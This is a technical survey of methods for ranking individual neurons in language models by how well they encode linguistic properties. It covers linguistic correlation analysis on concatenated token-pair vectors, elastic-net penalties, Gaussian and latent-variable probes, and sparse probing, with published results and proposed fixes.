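They used an encoding from earlier parsing research that turns a tree into three labels per word, and trained a separate probe for each label. The first label is that of the lowest common ancestor of the word and the next word. The second is how much deeper or shallower in the tree this ancestor is than the previous pair's. The third applies only to words that form a phrase on their own, and names that phrase. Together, the labels are enough to reconstruct the tree. In one of their examples, which contains the words "sold 1,214 cars in the U.S.", the lowest common ancestor of "sold" and "1,214" is the verb phrase. For "1,214" and "cars", it is a noun phrase one level down,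 and for "cars" and "in", it is the verb phrase again, one level up.

The researchers trained the probes on about 38,000 sentences and tested them on 5,500. The probes took as input the concatenated vectors of two adjacent words, from every third layer of the larger models and every second layer of DistilBERT. The researchers scored the trees by labelled F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted phrases that are correct, including their labels, and the share of true phrases that the probes found. RoBERTa reached 82.6, XLNet 80.5, BERT 80.4 and DistilBERT 79.9, while the BERT with random layers reached 51.4. BERT's score is 2.2 points higher than that of an earlier linear parser that used only the first word's vector from the final layer. The gain could come from the second word or from the additional layers.

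When the researchers replaced two thirds of the words in both the training and test data, RoBERTa's score fell to 72.8, still 28.1 points above the random network's.

The trees are also repeatable. The researchers rebuilt RoBERTa's trees twice, and the two sets agreed at an F1 of 96.3, whereas trees from two different models agreed at only 80 to 83. This shows that the probes' predictions are stable, but their weights may not be, since two probes can make the same predictions using different neurons. The same check on the neuron rankings would have been informative.

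The tree experiment uses only adjacent words and does not select neurons, so it cannot show which neurons encode phrase structure or how well one could find them.

### Other combined vectors

No one seems to have published a replication of the ranking result on pairs. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same project, again used nonsense sentences and found that dependency probes keep most of their accuracy on them. The project's publication list at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf has no titles from 2023 to 2025 that refer to neuron rankings.

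The closest comparison is the dependency experiment in the 2023 journal article. After retraining, the top-ranked neurons from concatenated vectors always beat random ones, but by less than a point. This supports the claim that ranking neurons on concatenated vectors is only slightly better than choosing them at random, which is a weaker claim than the one Arps and colleagues make.

Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) applied linguistic correlation analysis to vectors that combine many more than two tokens. In *RuSentEval*, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and trained probes to predict properties of the whole sentence, such as its length, the tense of its main verb and the depth of its syntax tree. They used five multilingual models, with 100,000 training sentences for each Russian task, and tuned both penalties on separate data.

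The top 20% of neurons for sentence length came mainly from the first four layers in four of the five models, and were spread over all the layers in the fifth, M-BART. For tree depth, the top neurons were spread over most layers in every model except M-BART. These patterns mostly agree with the accuracies of separate probes for each layer. But Mikhailov and colleagues use the ranking to compare layers, and that comparison does not show whether random neurons would have predicted the labels equally well. Averaging over a sentence may also discard much of its structure. The best single-layer linear probes identified the depth of Russian trees in only 45% to 47% of cases, with five equally common depths to choose from.

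Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) extended neuron-level analysis to speech in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, again using a single vector for each utterance.

A language model can also combine token vectors itself. In a 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons for tasks on pairs of sentences, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT and XLNet read both sentences as one input, along with a special token whose vector represents the whole input. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task and gave the probe only this token's vector, taken from all layers. Both penalty constants were 0.00001, a hundredth of what Arps and colleagues used.

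The following table gives the number of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the full probe's performance:

| Task | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 10 | 20 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 30 | 90 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 40 | 20 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 190 | 170 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 320 | 400 |

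For word-level tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and chunking, the same procedure needed 280 to 750 neurons. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the models need more capacity to store knowledge about every word, but learn to condense information about a whole input into a few high-level features.

Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. It trains the special token's vector to contain the task's answer, which is one of only two or three labels. Many other sets of ten neurons might do as well after such training. Still, a relation between two pieces of text doesn't by itself require many neurons. In these experiments, all the neurons come from a single vector that the model has already built from both sentences, whereas Arps and colleagues left the combining to the probe.

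## Why a ranking can fail on combined vectors

Arps and colleagues call selecting neurons for token pairs "problematic" because the ranked list contains neurons from both tokens. The ranking may also fail for at least four other reasons. The probe may be too simple for relations between words, the weight may be spread across similar neurons, neurons for rare labels may fill the top of the list, and the penalties may not suit the task. Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these causes, so how much each one contributed is conjecture, even where the mechanism follows from the mathematics.

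In the retraining test on pairs, random sets of neurons seem to have done as well as top-ranked ones in some cases. A cause can explain this only if it harms the top-ranked set more than it harms a random set of the same size.

### Two entries for each neuron

Each neuron appears in the ranking twice, once for each token, so a cutoff can keep one copy and drop the other.

For example, a probe that computes the distance between two tokens needs both copies of a neuron that tracks position. If the cut removes the first copy, the probe cannot distinguish a pair at positions 2 and 10 from a pair at positions 9 and 10.

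This follows from how the vector is built, and it makes the list hard to interpret. The top 10% of the list is 1,997 positions, which could belong to anywhere from 999 to 1,997 different neurons.

However, random selection also separates copies. In a random tenth of the positions, each neuron has a 1% chance of keeping both copies. On average, about 100 neurons would keep both copies and about 1,800 would keep only one. A top-ranked set should keep both copies of more neurons than that if both copies of an important neuron tend to have large weights. Separated copies alone therefore can't explain why the top-ranked set does no better than a random one.

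The mixed list could still do worse than a random one if most of its top positions come from the first token. This may happen because the first token is much more informative than the second. A random set takes about half its positions from each token. In the extreme case, a new probe would receive no positions from the second token and could hardly exceed 66.5%, RoBERTa's accuracy with the whole first token. Counting the top-ranked positions from each token would show whether the list was unbalanced.

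### Relations that a linear probe cannot represent

For a pair of tokens with vectors x_i and x_j, a linear probe computes each label's total as

u · x_i + v · x_j + b

where u and v are the label's weights for the two tokens and b is a constant. Each token adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other token is. The probe therefore cannot represent an interaction, in which the meaning of one activation depends on the other.

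Take a sentence with two clauses, and a neuron whose activation is +1 for words in the first clause and −1 for words in the second. The task is to predict whether two words are in the same clause. With m and n for the two activations, the probe should answer "same" when um + vn + b is positive and "different" when it is negative:

| First token (m) | Second token (n) | Correct answer | Requirement |
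|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | same | u + v + b > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | same | −u − v + b > 0 |
| +1 | −1 | different | u − v + b < 0 |
| −1 | +1 | different | −u + v + b < 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. If the four cases are equally common, training leaves both weights at zero. The neuron then ranks at the bottom, although its two activations fully determine the answer.

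The real task is less extreme because the language model has already related the words. The vector for "city" in "in the city" can reflect that the word is inside a prepositional phrase, so the probe doesn't have to infer this from the pair. A linear probe on RoBERTa's concatenated vectors gets more than 80% of pairs right, and Arps and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier work that used more complex probes. They always put the earlier token first, so distance is a simple subtraction. If the tokens came in either order, the probe would need the absolute difference between their positions, which a linear probe can't compute either.

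This limitation also can't explain the result of the retraining test. The retrained probe is linear too, so it can't use a neuron that matters only through interactions, whether the neuron was chosen by the ranking or at random. The limitation does mean that a linear ranking may miss neurons that encode relations between words.

### Weight shared among similar neurons

Zou and Hastie prove that the elastic net gives identical predictors identical weights whenever λ2 is above zero. A probe that puts a total weight of 1 on ten neurons with identical activations therefore gives each neuron a weight of 0.1.

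Another neuron with a weaker, unrelated signal and a weight of 0.15 would rank first, ahead of the ten neurons that carry the strong signal, even though their combined weight is nearly seven times its own. If a retraining test keeps only one neuron, choosing by rank keeps the weak signal, while choosing at random keeps the strong one ten times out of eleven. Random selection can therefore beat a ranking that reflects the probe's weights perfectly.

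Duplicates can also do harm by ranking too high. If the ten identical neurons have weights of 0.1 and ten unrelated ones have weights of 0.09, the top ten all carry the same signal. Ten neurons drawn at random from these twenty would carry about six different signals.

With the L1 penalty alone, one of the ten could rank first and the other nine at the bottom, so a classifier retrained on either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked neurons would do well.

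Real neurons are rarely identical, so Zou and Hastie also give a limit for predictors that are merely correlated. In linear regression with standardised predictors, the weights β_i and β_j of two predictors with correlation ρ satisfy

|β_i − β_j| / Σ|y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ2

where Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute values of the outcome. With a correlation of 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.2 for λ2 = 1 but 20 for λ2 = 0.01. A weak L2 penalty therefore guarantees very little grouping. The original proof requires both weights to have the same sign, but Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that the limit also holds when the signs differ.

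To compare two tokens, a probe needs to give weights of opposite sign to a neuron's two copies, one for each token. If the neuron's activations for the two tokens are highly correlated across pairs, a strong L2 penalty forces these weights close together. This rules out weights of −1 and +1, and both copies may end up with small weights and low ranks. Nobody has measured how strong the correlation between copies is, but some is likely because some neurons probably reflect the whole sentence and because the task includes pairs made of the same token twice.

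In their 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues measured how similar the neurons of BERT and XLNet are on single tokens. They recorded the activations on about 44,000 words and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons. They then grouped the neurons, using 1 minus the absolute correlation as the distance, and trained new probes on one random neuron from each group. With a distance threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy on average.

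Neurons in the same group can differ a great deal, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3. These figures therefore don't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons are near-copies of others. When Dalvi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or adjacent layers. In their 2023 article, Durrani and colleagues attribute redundancy partly to the models' excess capacity and partly to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

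Redundancy can explain why random sets of neurons do nearly as well as top-ranked ones after retraining. But it affects single tokens too, so it can't by itself explain why a ranking would work worse on token pairs.

### Rare labels and scarce data

For the preprint, Arps and colleagues trained a probe with 559,104 weights on 100,000 pairs, which is 5.6 weights per pair. They trained their probe for simple chunking, which had 39,936 weights, on 10,000 sentences. Judging by the length of the test sentences, those contain about 160,000 words, which gives about 0.25 weights per word.

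The comparison exaggerates the shortage for common labels, because every pair helps to set the weights of all 28 labels. But the shortage is real for the rarest labels, each of which makes up only about 1.8% of the training data even after rebalancing, or roughly 1,800 pairs for 19,968 weights. Many different sets of weights would fit so few examples about equally well, so the order of the positions for such a label is partly arbitrary.

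The ranking algorithm nevertheless gives every label equal influence. If every label contributed the same number of positions and none overlapped, 86% of the positions at the top of the list would come from the 24 rarer labels, which cover only 7% of the pairs. A random set of positions has no such bias, so here it could give higher overall accuracy than the top-ranked positions.

The published version apparently did not rebalance the labels, and there the L1 penalty may have made the problem worse. Moving a weight away from zero costs λ1 = 0.001 per unit of weight. In return, it can lower the average cross-entropy by at most 2sA per unit, where s is the label's share of the training pairs and A is the largest absolute activation. For a label with 0.02% of the pairs and activations no larger than 2, the gain is at most 0.0008 per unit. This is less than the cost, so the best value for every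 one of the label's weights is zero. Thirteen of the 28 labels are this rare. (Some neurons may have larger activations and escape the limit.)

Gradient descent seldom reaches exactly zero, so these labels probably keep tiny weights in no meaningful order, and the algorithm still ranks positions by them. When one position has most of a label's weight mass, the first 1% includes only that position, but when all 19,968 weights are about equally small, it includes 200. Thirteen such labels would together add about 2,400 arbitrary positions at this step, more than enough to fill the top tenth of the list, so the top-ranked set would be little better than a random one.

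The algorithm makes this possible, but whether it happened is conjecture, because that depends on weights the researchers did not publish. Even if it did happen, it would not necessarily ruin a ranking. Part-of-speech tag sets also include very rare tags, and their rankings did well in the masking test.

### Penalties that do not suit the task

NeuroX sets both penalty constants to zero by default, so Arps and colleagues must have chosen their value of 0.001 deliberately, though they do not explain why. The value is not unreasonable in itself, since the automatic search in the 2020 study picked the same λ1 for parts of speech in BERT. But for CCG supertags, which are closer to lowest common ancestors, the search picked a λ1 a hundred times smaller.

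An L1 penalty that is too strong erases the order of the less important neurons. For example, three uncorrelated predictors might have weights of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.01 without a penalty. With a λ1 of 1, the linear regression formula of Zou and Hastie turns these into 0.4, 0 and 0, so the second and third predictors tie, although the second's weight was 45 times as large. If only 2% of the positions keep a nonzero weight, a "top 20%" set consists of those positions and another 18% chosen arbitrarily.

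A penalty that is too weak lets the probe fit noise in the training data and barely determines how the probe divides weight among similar neurons.

The dependency experiment by Durrani and colleagues is some evidence that the penalties matter. It used concatenated vectors of the same length and about 30 labels, so it shared most of the features that could have caused trouble for Arps and colleagues, yet its top-ranked positions always did slightly better than random ones. Unlike Arps and colleagues, Durrani and colleagues chose their penalties by grid search and averaged the accuracies over three runs. But the tasks also differ, and dependency labels may be more evenly distributed than the labels of lowest common ancestors.

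### Averaged vectors

Averaging the two vectors gives each neuron a single entry, but the information it loses affects the ranking as well as the accuracy.

Suppose the best weights for a neuron's two copies are u and v. In linear regression, if the copies are uncorrelated with each other and with all other neurons, and vary equally, the best weight for their average is u + v. The table compares this with √(u² + v²), which measures the size of the two weights together:

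| Neuron | Weight for first token (u) | Weight for second token (v) | Weight for the average | √(u² + v²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, measures distance | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B, matters for the first token | +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| C, matters equally for both | +0.7 | +0.7 | 1.4 | 0.99 |

On averaged vectors, neuron C ranks first and neuron A last. Averaging therefore favours neurons that do the same job for both tokens and misses those that compare them. On concatenated vectors, the first copy of B ranks first, followed by both copies of A. Ranking by the last column would keep each neuron's copies together and put A first.

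### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to rank neurons instead of positions. A researcher can train the usual probe on concatenated vectors and combine the weights of each neuron's two copies, as in the last column of the table. A more thorough option is to change the penalty during training. The group lasso replaces a label's L1 penalty with

λ Σ_k √(u_k² + v_k²)

where k runs over the 9,984 neurons. This penalty sets both of a neuron's weights to zero or neither. The method needs to know the groups in advance, which is easy here because each group is one neuron's two copies. The developer alliedtoasters already uses the group lasso in a probing package, but to select layers. For token pairs, the test would be to retrain a probe on, say, the top 500 neurons with both copies and compare it with probes on 500 random neurons with both copies. If the ranking did clearly better in this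 comparison than in the original one, separated copies were part of the problem.

One could also rank each token's neurons separately and take equally many from both lists, so that the first token's neurons don't displace the second's. Separate lists would also show whether the same neurons matter for both tokens. Both lists should come from a probe trained on the two tokens together, because a probe that receives only one token can't measure how useful a neuron is for comparing them. If the researcher prefers the original mixed list, the random baseline should contain the same number of positions from each token as the top-ranked set does.

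To find out whether interactions matter, a researcher could add the product of each neuron's two activations as an extra input. This adds 9,984 inputs, while multiplying every neuron in one token by every neuron in the other would add nearly 100 million. In the example with two clauses, the product is +1 for words in the same clause and −1 otherwise, so a single weight solves the task. If adding the 9,984 products hardly raised accuracy, a linear probe would probably be good enough for the task being studied.

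One can check whether rare labels affect the ranking by building it from only the four most common labels and testing it on pairs with those labels. If the top-ranked neurons then beat random ones, pooling the labels caused the failure. One can also count how many positions each label adds in the algorithm's first steps. A label that adds hundreds at once probably has no informative weights.

Tuning the penalties takes more computation. The search procedure in Durrani and colleagues (2023) tests seven values for each of the two constants, or 49 combinations. Arps and colleagues used one combination throughout, and all their experiments on pairs with a single 12-layer model took about 15 hours on one graphics card. Searching on a sample of the pairs would take less time. The search should use separate data and ideally a retraining test instead of a masking test, since the ranking failed under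 retraining.

In 2020, Dalvi and colleagues tried one of the repairs on single vectors by removing similar neurons before ranking the rest. They first found the lowest layer at which a probe came within 1% of the full network's performance and discarded the layers above it. They then kept one neuron from each group of correlated neurons and applied linguistic correlation analysis. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, this cut the input from 9,984 neurons to 2,304 and then to 300, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%.

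Over four word-level tasks, the complete procedure needed an average of 425 neurons in BERT and 400 in XLNet. (Judging by the study's text, the column headings for word-level and sentence-level tasks seem to be swapped in its table.) Without the first two steps, the ranking needed an average of 425 neurons in BERT and 480 in XLNet, under a looser accuracy threshold. Removing similar neurons may therefore have helped a little, but the researchers removed layers at the same time and did not compare the result with random neurons.

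NeuroX includes a function that groups neurons in this way and returns a list without the redundant ones. On concatenated vectors, it could put a neuron's two copies in the same group and discard one. The probe could then no longer compare the tokens. It would be safer to group the neurons on single-token vectors and keep both copies of each neuron that remains.

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these repairs on lowest common ancestors. Any such test would need many random draws of neurons, because a single draw can mislead. Suppose the top-ranked set scores 83.0%, and random sets of the same size average 82.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single random set outscores the top-ranked one about 11% of the time. With one independent draw at each of six sizes, the chance that a random set scores higher at least once is 49%.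 Twenty or more draws at each size would show whether the ranking is worse than random selection or only slightly better.

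## Other ranking methods and how far they agree

Linguistic correlation analysis measures a neuron's importance by its weight in one linear probe. Other methods rank neurons by their average activations or by how much they improve a probe's predictions. Still others search directly for the best small set of neurons. If very different methods selected the same neurons, the result would depend less on the penalties and other choices that make weights hard to interpret.

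### Ranking by average activation

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. For each neuron, the researcher computes q(z), its average activation over all words with the label z, and then adds up the differences between labels:

r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

The neuron with the largest r ranks first. If a neuron's averages for three labels are 3, 0 and 0, the differences are 3, 3 and 0, so r is 6. (The formula counts each pair of labels twice, which doesn't affect the order.)

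Probeless requires only averaging and sorting, with no penalties to tune, and exact copies of a neuron get the same score. But doubling a neuron's activations doubles its score, and the score ignores how much the neuron varies within a label. A neuron with averages of 5 and 4 for two labels outranks one with averages of 1 and 0.5, even if the first varies so much that it hardly separates the labels and the second separates them perfectly.

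With many labels, Probeless favours neurons that divide the labels into large groups. For example, with 44 part-of-speech tags, a neuron that averages 3 for one tag and 0 for the rest scores 43 × 3 = 129, the sum of the differences between its averages for each pair of tags. A neuron that averages 1 for half the tags and 0 for the other half scores 22 × 22 = 484.

Intersection over union, another method that doesn't use a probe, sets an activation threshold for each neuron and compares the words on which the neuron exceeds it with the words that have the label. Suppose a text has 100 nouns, and a neuron exceeds its threshold on 80 words, 60 of them nouns. The score is the 60 words in both groups divided by the 120 in at least one, or 0.5.

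### One penalty instead of two

The lasso-only and ridge-only probes minimise the same loss as linguistic correlation analysis, but with λ2 set to zero for the lasso and λ1 set to zero for ridge. Both also rank neurons by absolute weight. With the lasso, a researcher can raise λ1 until only the desired number of neurons have nonzero weights. Ridge has only the L2 penalty, so it keeps every neuron.

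### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that any ranking by weight would be fragile, because weights depend on the penalties, on correlations between neurons and on differences in their variance. They preferred to choose neurons by how well a probe predicts held-out labels from them. A greedy search does this by adding the best remaining neuron at each step. With an ordinary probe, finding 50 of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer this way would require training over 37,000 probes.

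Their Gaussian probe needs training only once. For each label v, it models the activations h as a multivariate normal distribution N with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label, where p(v) is the label's frequency:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from the means and their rows and columns from the covariance matrices. The ranking works as follows:

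1. Estimate the means and covariances from the training words, with a weak prior that keeps the estimates usable when there are more neurons than words.
2. Add each remaining neuron in turn to the chosen set, and sum log p(v | h) for the correct labels of the held-out words.
3. Keep the neuron that gives the highest sum, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 for past-tense verbs and −2 for present-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the tenses are equally common, a verb with an activation of 1 has a 0.98 probability of being past tense. A near-copy of this neuron would add almost nothing to the sum, so the search would not select it. This avoids much of the trouble that similar neurons cause in a ranking by weight.

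The Gaussian probe can also use information that a linear probe and Probeless both miss. If a neuron is always near 0 for nouns and either −3 or 3 for other words, its average may be the same for both groups, but the Gaussian probe can identify the nouns by their smaller spread.

In principle, this would help with pairs of tokens. If a neuron is +1 for words in a sentence's first clause and −1 for words in its second, its two copies in a concatenated vector are positively correlated when the two words share a clause and negatively correlated when they don't, so the covariance matrices separate the two cases. But neither copy is informative alone, so a search that adds one neuron at a time would gain nothing by adding either one first. Adding both copies at once would solve this, though nobody seems to have tried it.

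Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to the final layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages, for properties such as tense, number and gender. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured most of the information that the probe could find, and two were enough to largely separate English past and present tense. The method's weakness is that it assumes activations follow a normal distribution, and many don't. Beyond a certain point, adding neurons lowered the researchers' estimate of the information in the set, although a larger set can't contain less information.

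### One probe for every subset

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, kept the linear probe but trained it to work with any subset of neurons. At each training step, the procedure draws random subsets, sets the other neurons to zero, and adjusts the probe's weights to predict the labels from the rest. It also learns which neurons to draw. In the simpler version, neuron d has a positive number w_d and enters the subset with probability w_d/(1 + w_d), so a neuron with w_d = 3 enters three times in four. The other version first draws the size of the subset, with all sizes equally likely. An extra term in the objective rewards variety in the subsets drawn. After training, a greedy search selects neurons as it does for the Gaussian probe.

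The probe used in linguistic correlation analysis is the special case in which every training step uses all the neurons. No neurons are missing during training, but the masking test then sets most of them to zero.

Stańczak and colleagues measured the effect on multilingual BERT, using 29 combinations of a language and a grammatical property. They drew 100 random subsets of each size, zeroed the other neurons and computed the normalised mutual information. This measure is 1 if the probe is always right and certain, 0 if it does no better than the labels' overall frequencies, and negative if it does worse. The averages were as follows, with the better version of the new probe:

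| Neurons kept | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable probe | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian probe | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

The ordinary linear probe is the best of the three with all 768 neurons, but with 100 random neurons it does worse than predicting from the label frequencies alone. For six of the combinations, the researchers also trained a new linear probe on each subset, and these probes scored 0.52 with 100 neurons. As in Durrani and colleagues' tests, a retrained probe performs much better on random neurons than a masked probe does. The Gaussian probe's scores fall sharply because it makes very confident mistakes. Its accuracy, which doesn't depend on confidence, was often higher than the latent-variable probe's.

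This experiment compares probes rather than rankings. Stańczak and colleagues then used the greedy search to select neurons for the linear probe too, so they did not test a ranking by weight.

### Searching for the best k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted a linear probe to at most k neurons and looked for the best set of that size. They studied seven language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a text is in French.

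Even a vector of 768 numbers contains 75 million sets of three neurons. The researchers first discard the neurons whose average activations differ least between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they then use a cutting-plane algorithm, which proposes one set after another and derives bounds on how well the remaining sets could do. It stops when no remaining set could beat the best one so far. This proves that the set is optimal among the neurons kept in the first step, but a set that includes a discarded neuron could still be better.

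For larger k, they use adaptive thresholding. They train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, train a new probe on the rest, and repeat until k neurons remain. Retraining helps with near-copies, such as the ten identical neurons with weights of 0.1 that rank below a weaker neuron with a weight of 0.15. If the first round drops five of the copies, each of the other five gets a weight of 0.2 in the next probe and ranks above the weaker neuron.

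Gurnee and colleagues note that the sparsest probe can leave out important neurons that are redundant in the training data. The set of neurons that best predicts a feature may therefore not include every neuron that carries it.

A high score on the training data can also be misleading, because the neuron may respond to unrelated text too. For compound words such as "prime factors", the researchers found many single neurons that separated the compound almost perfectly from phrases with only one of its words. In a larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations.

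They also warn against combining tokens. When a feature belongs to a stretch of text, they average the activations over its tokens, which may make a neuron that responds only to French nouns look like one that responds to French in general.

Gurnee and colleagues study neurons inside a layer's feed-forward block, while linguistic correlation analysis usually ranks positions in the vectors passed between layers. The feed-forward neurons come directly after a function that acts on each number separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for the vectors passed between layers, where a feature could lie along any combination of positions. If so, part-of-speech information in a layer's output could be concentrated in a single direction and still appear spread over hundreds of neurons. That would be a problem for every method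 that ranks positions in those vectors, although the two BERT neurons that largely separate English tenses suggest that some features do line up with single positions.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

Most researchers evaluate a ranking with the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov object that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. A strong probe, for example, can do well even with poorly chosen neurons.

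To separate the two, they paired each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They ranked neurons by linguistic correlation analysis, the Gaussian method and Probeless, and used each ranking in normal and reversed order. With a random ranking, this made seven rankings and 14 combinations of ranking and probe. The labels came from 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, with 52 language-attribute pairs because not every language has every attribute. With layers 2, 7 and 12, this gave 156 configurations for each of two models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They trained the probes on sets of up to 150 of a layer's 768 neurons.

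They changed one step of linguistic correlation analysis, sorting neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels instead of merging the labels' separate lists. They thought the original algorithm takes the same number of neurons from every label, however many are important for it. This isn't quite accurate, since a label with evenly spread weights contributes more neurons, but labels with few useful neurons do take up places near the top. The simpler sort gave better results in early experiments. That conflicts with the poor scores of the "weight magnitude" baseline in Durrani and colleagues (2023), and is another reason to doubt that the baseline was a plain sort by absolute weight.

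In almost half of the configurations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random ranking, and the random ranking beat every reversed one, with either probe. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe did better with random or reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked ones. In others, the Gaussian probe failed to model the activations, and the linear probe beat it in the same way.

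Memorisation seems to explain part of the Gaussian probe's success. Beyond a certain set size, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration. It also won with badly chosen neurons in most part-of-speech configurations, and that task includes many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, which a probe can memorise.

The objection is most serious for comparisons between methods, because each ranking comes with its own probe. It matters less for Durrani and colleagues' comparison of top-ranked and random neurons after retraining, because that comparison uses the same kind of probe for both sets.

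Some results favour linguistic correlation analysis. Over all configurations, both probes did significantly better with top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with reversed rankings. The linear method also gave similar results across configurations. For small sets, however, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian method's neurons than with those from the linear ranking. The linear ranking became better as the sets grew, and with 150 neurons the linear probe using the linear ranking significantly outperformed the Gaussian probe using the Gaussian ranking.

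Antverg and Belinkov say this happens because the greedy search considers every set of one neuron but a smaller and smaller fraction of sets as they get larger, and because it neglects neurons that aren't normally distributed. The Gaussian ranking probably does better early on because it avoids near-copies, which waste places in a small set but matter less in a large one.

### Random neurons in small sets

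*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* gives figures for small sets in BERT. For each of 20 part-of-speech tags, the researchers trained a linear probe without penalties to distinguish words with the tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the average accuracies over all tags and layers:

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
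|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Random selection scores 10 to 14 points below the rankings with 30 neurons, but only 3 to 6 points below with 100. The researchers conclude that the probe can learn the task from almost any neurons, and that the test favours rankings that come from a similar probe. The second claim has weaker support because, although the ridge ranking leads throughout, the lasso ranking also comes from a linear probe and is at most a point better than Probeless.

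*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* extends the comparison to much smaller shares of the neurons and to newer Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They represented each sentence by joining the model's vectors for its last token, usually a punctuation mark, across all layers. These models process text from left to right, so the last token's vectors can reflect the whole sentence.

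One study raised the L1 penalty of a lasso probe until only 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons had nonzero weights. It then trained a ridge probe on each selected set and compared it with the average for probes trained on 30 random sets of the same size. At 0.01%, the selected set has about 4 neurons in the smallest Llama model and 16 in the largest Gemma model.

The main test used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Probes that used all the neurons in a model's best layer gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 80% to 88% of pairs. Random sets of neurons from all layers also did fairly well, which suggests that the information is spread widely through the model. But the lasso-selected neurons did better, and the gap grew as the sets got smaller. Even the sets of about ten neurons worked well.

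This is good evidence that probe weights can identify unusually informative neurons, because the researchers averaged over many random sets and tested the neurons on sentences quite unlike the training data. The task had only two labels, so there were no lists to merge. Each sentence was represented by a single token's vectors, in which the model had already combined information from the sentence's words. The result therefore doesn't show that weights would work as well on the concatenated vectors of two tokens.

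### Voting among methods

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* also compares each ranking with the others, on the assumption that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. The study trains a yes-or-no probe for each label, so here linguistic correlation analysis simply sorts neurons by their absolute weights.

The first score, AvgOverlap, compares the top s neurons of two methods, S_1 and S_2, by

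o = |S_1 ∩ S_2| / |S_1 ∪ S_2|

and averages the result over all the other methods. Two lists of ten that share five neurons have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The second score, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Each of the other methods gives a neuron more points the higher it ranks, the neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the score is the method's overlap with that list.

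The researchers computed both for part-of-speech tags in BERT, averaging over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons of layers 1, 6 and 12:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linguistic correlation analysis | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

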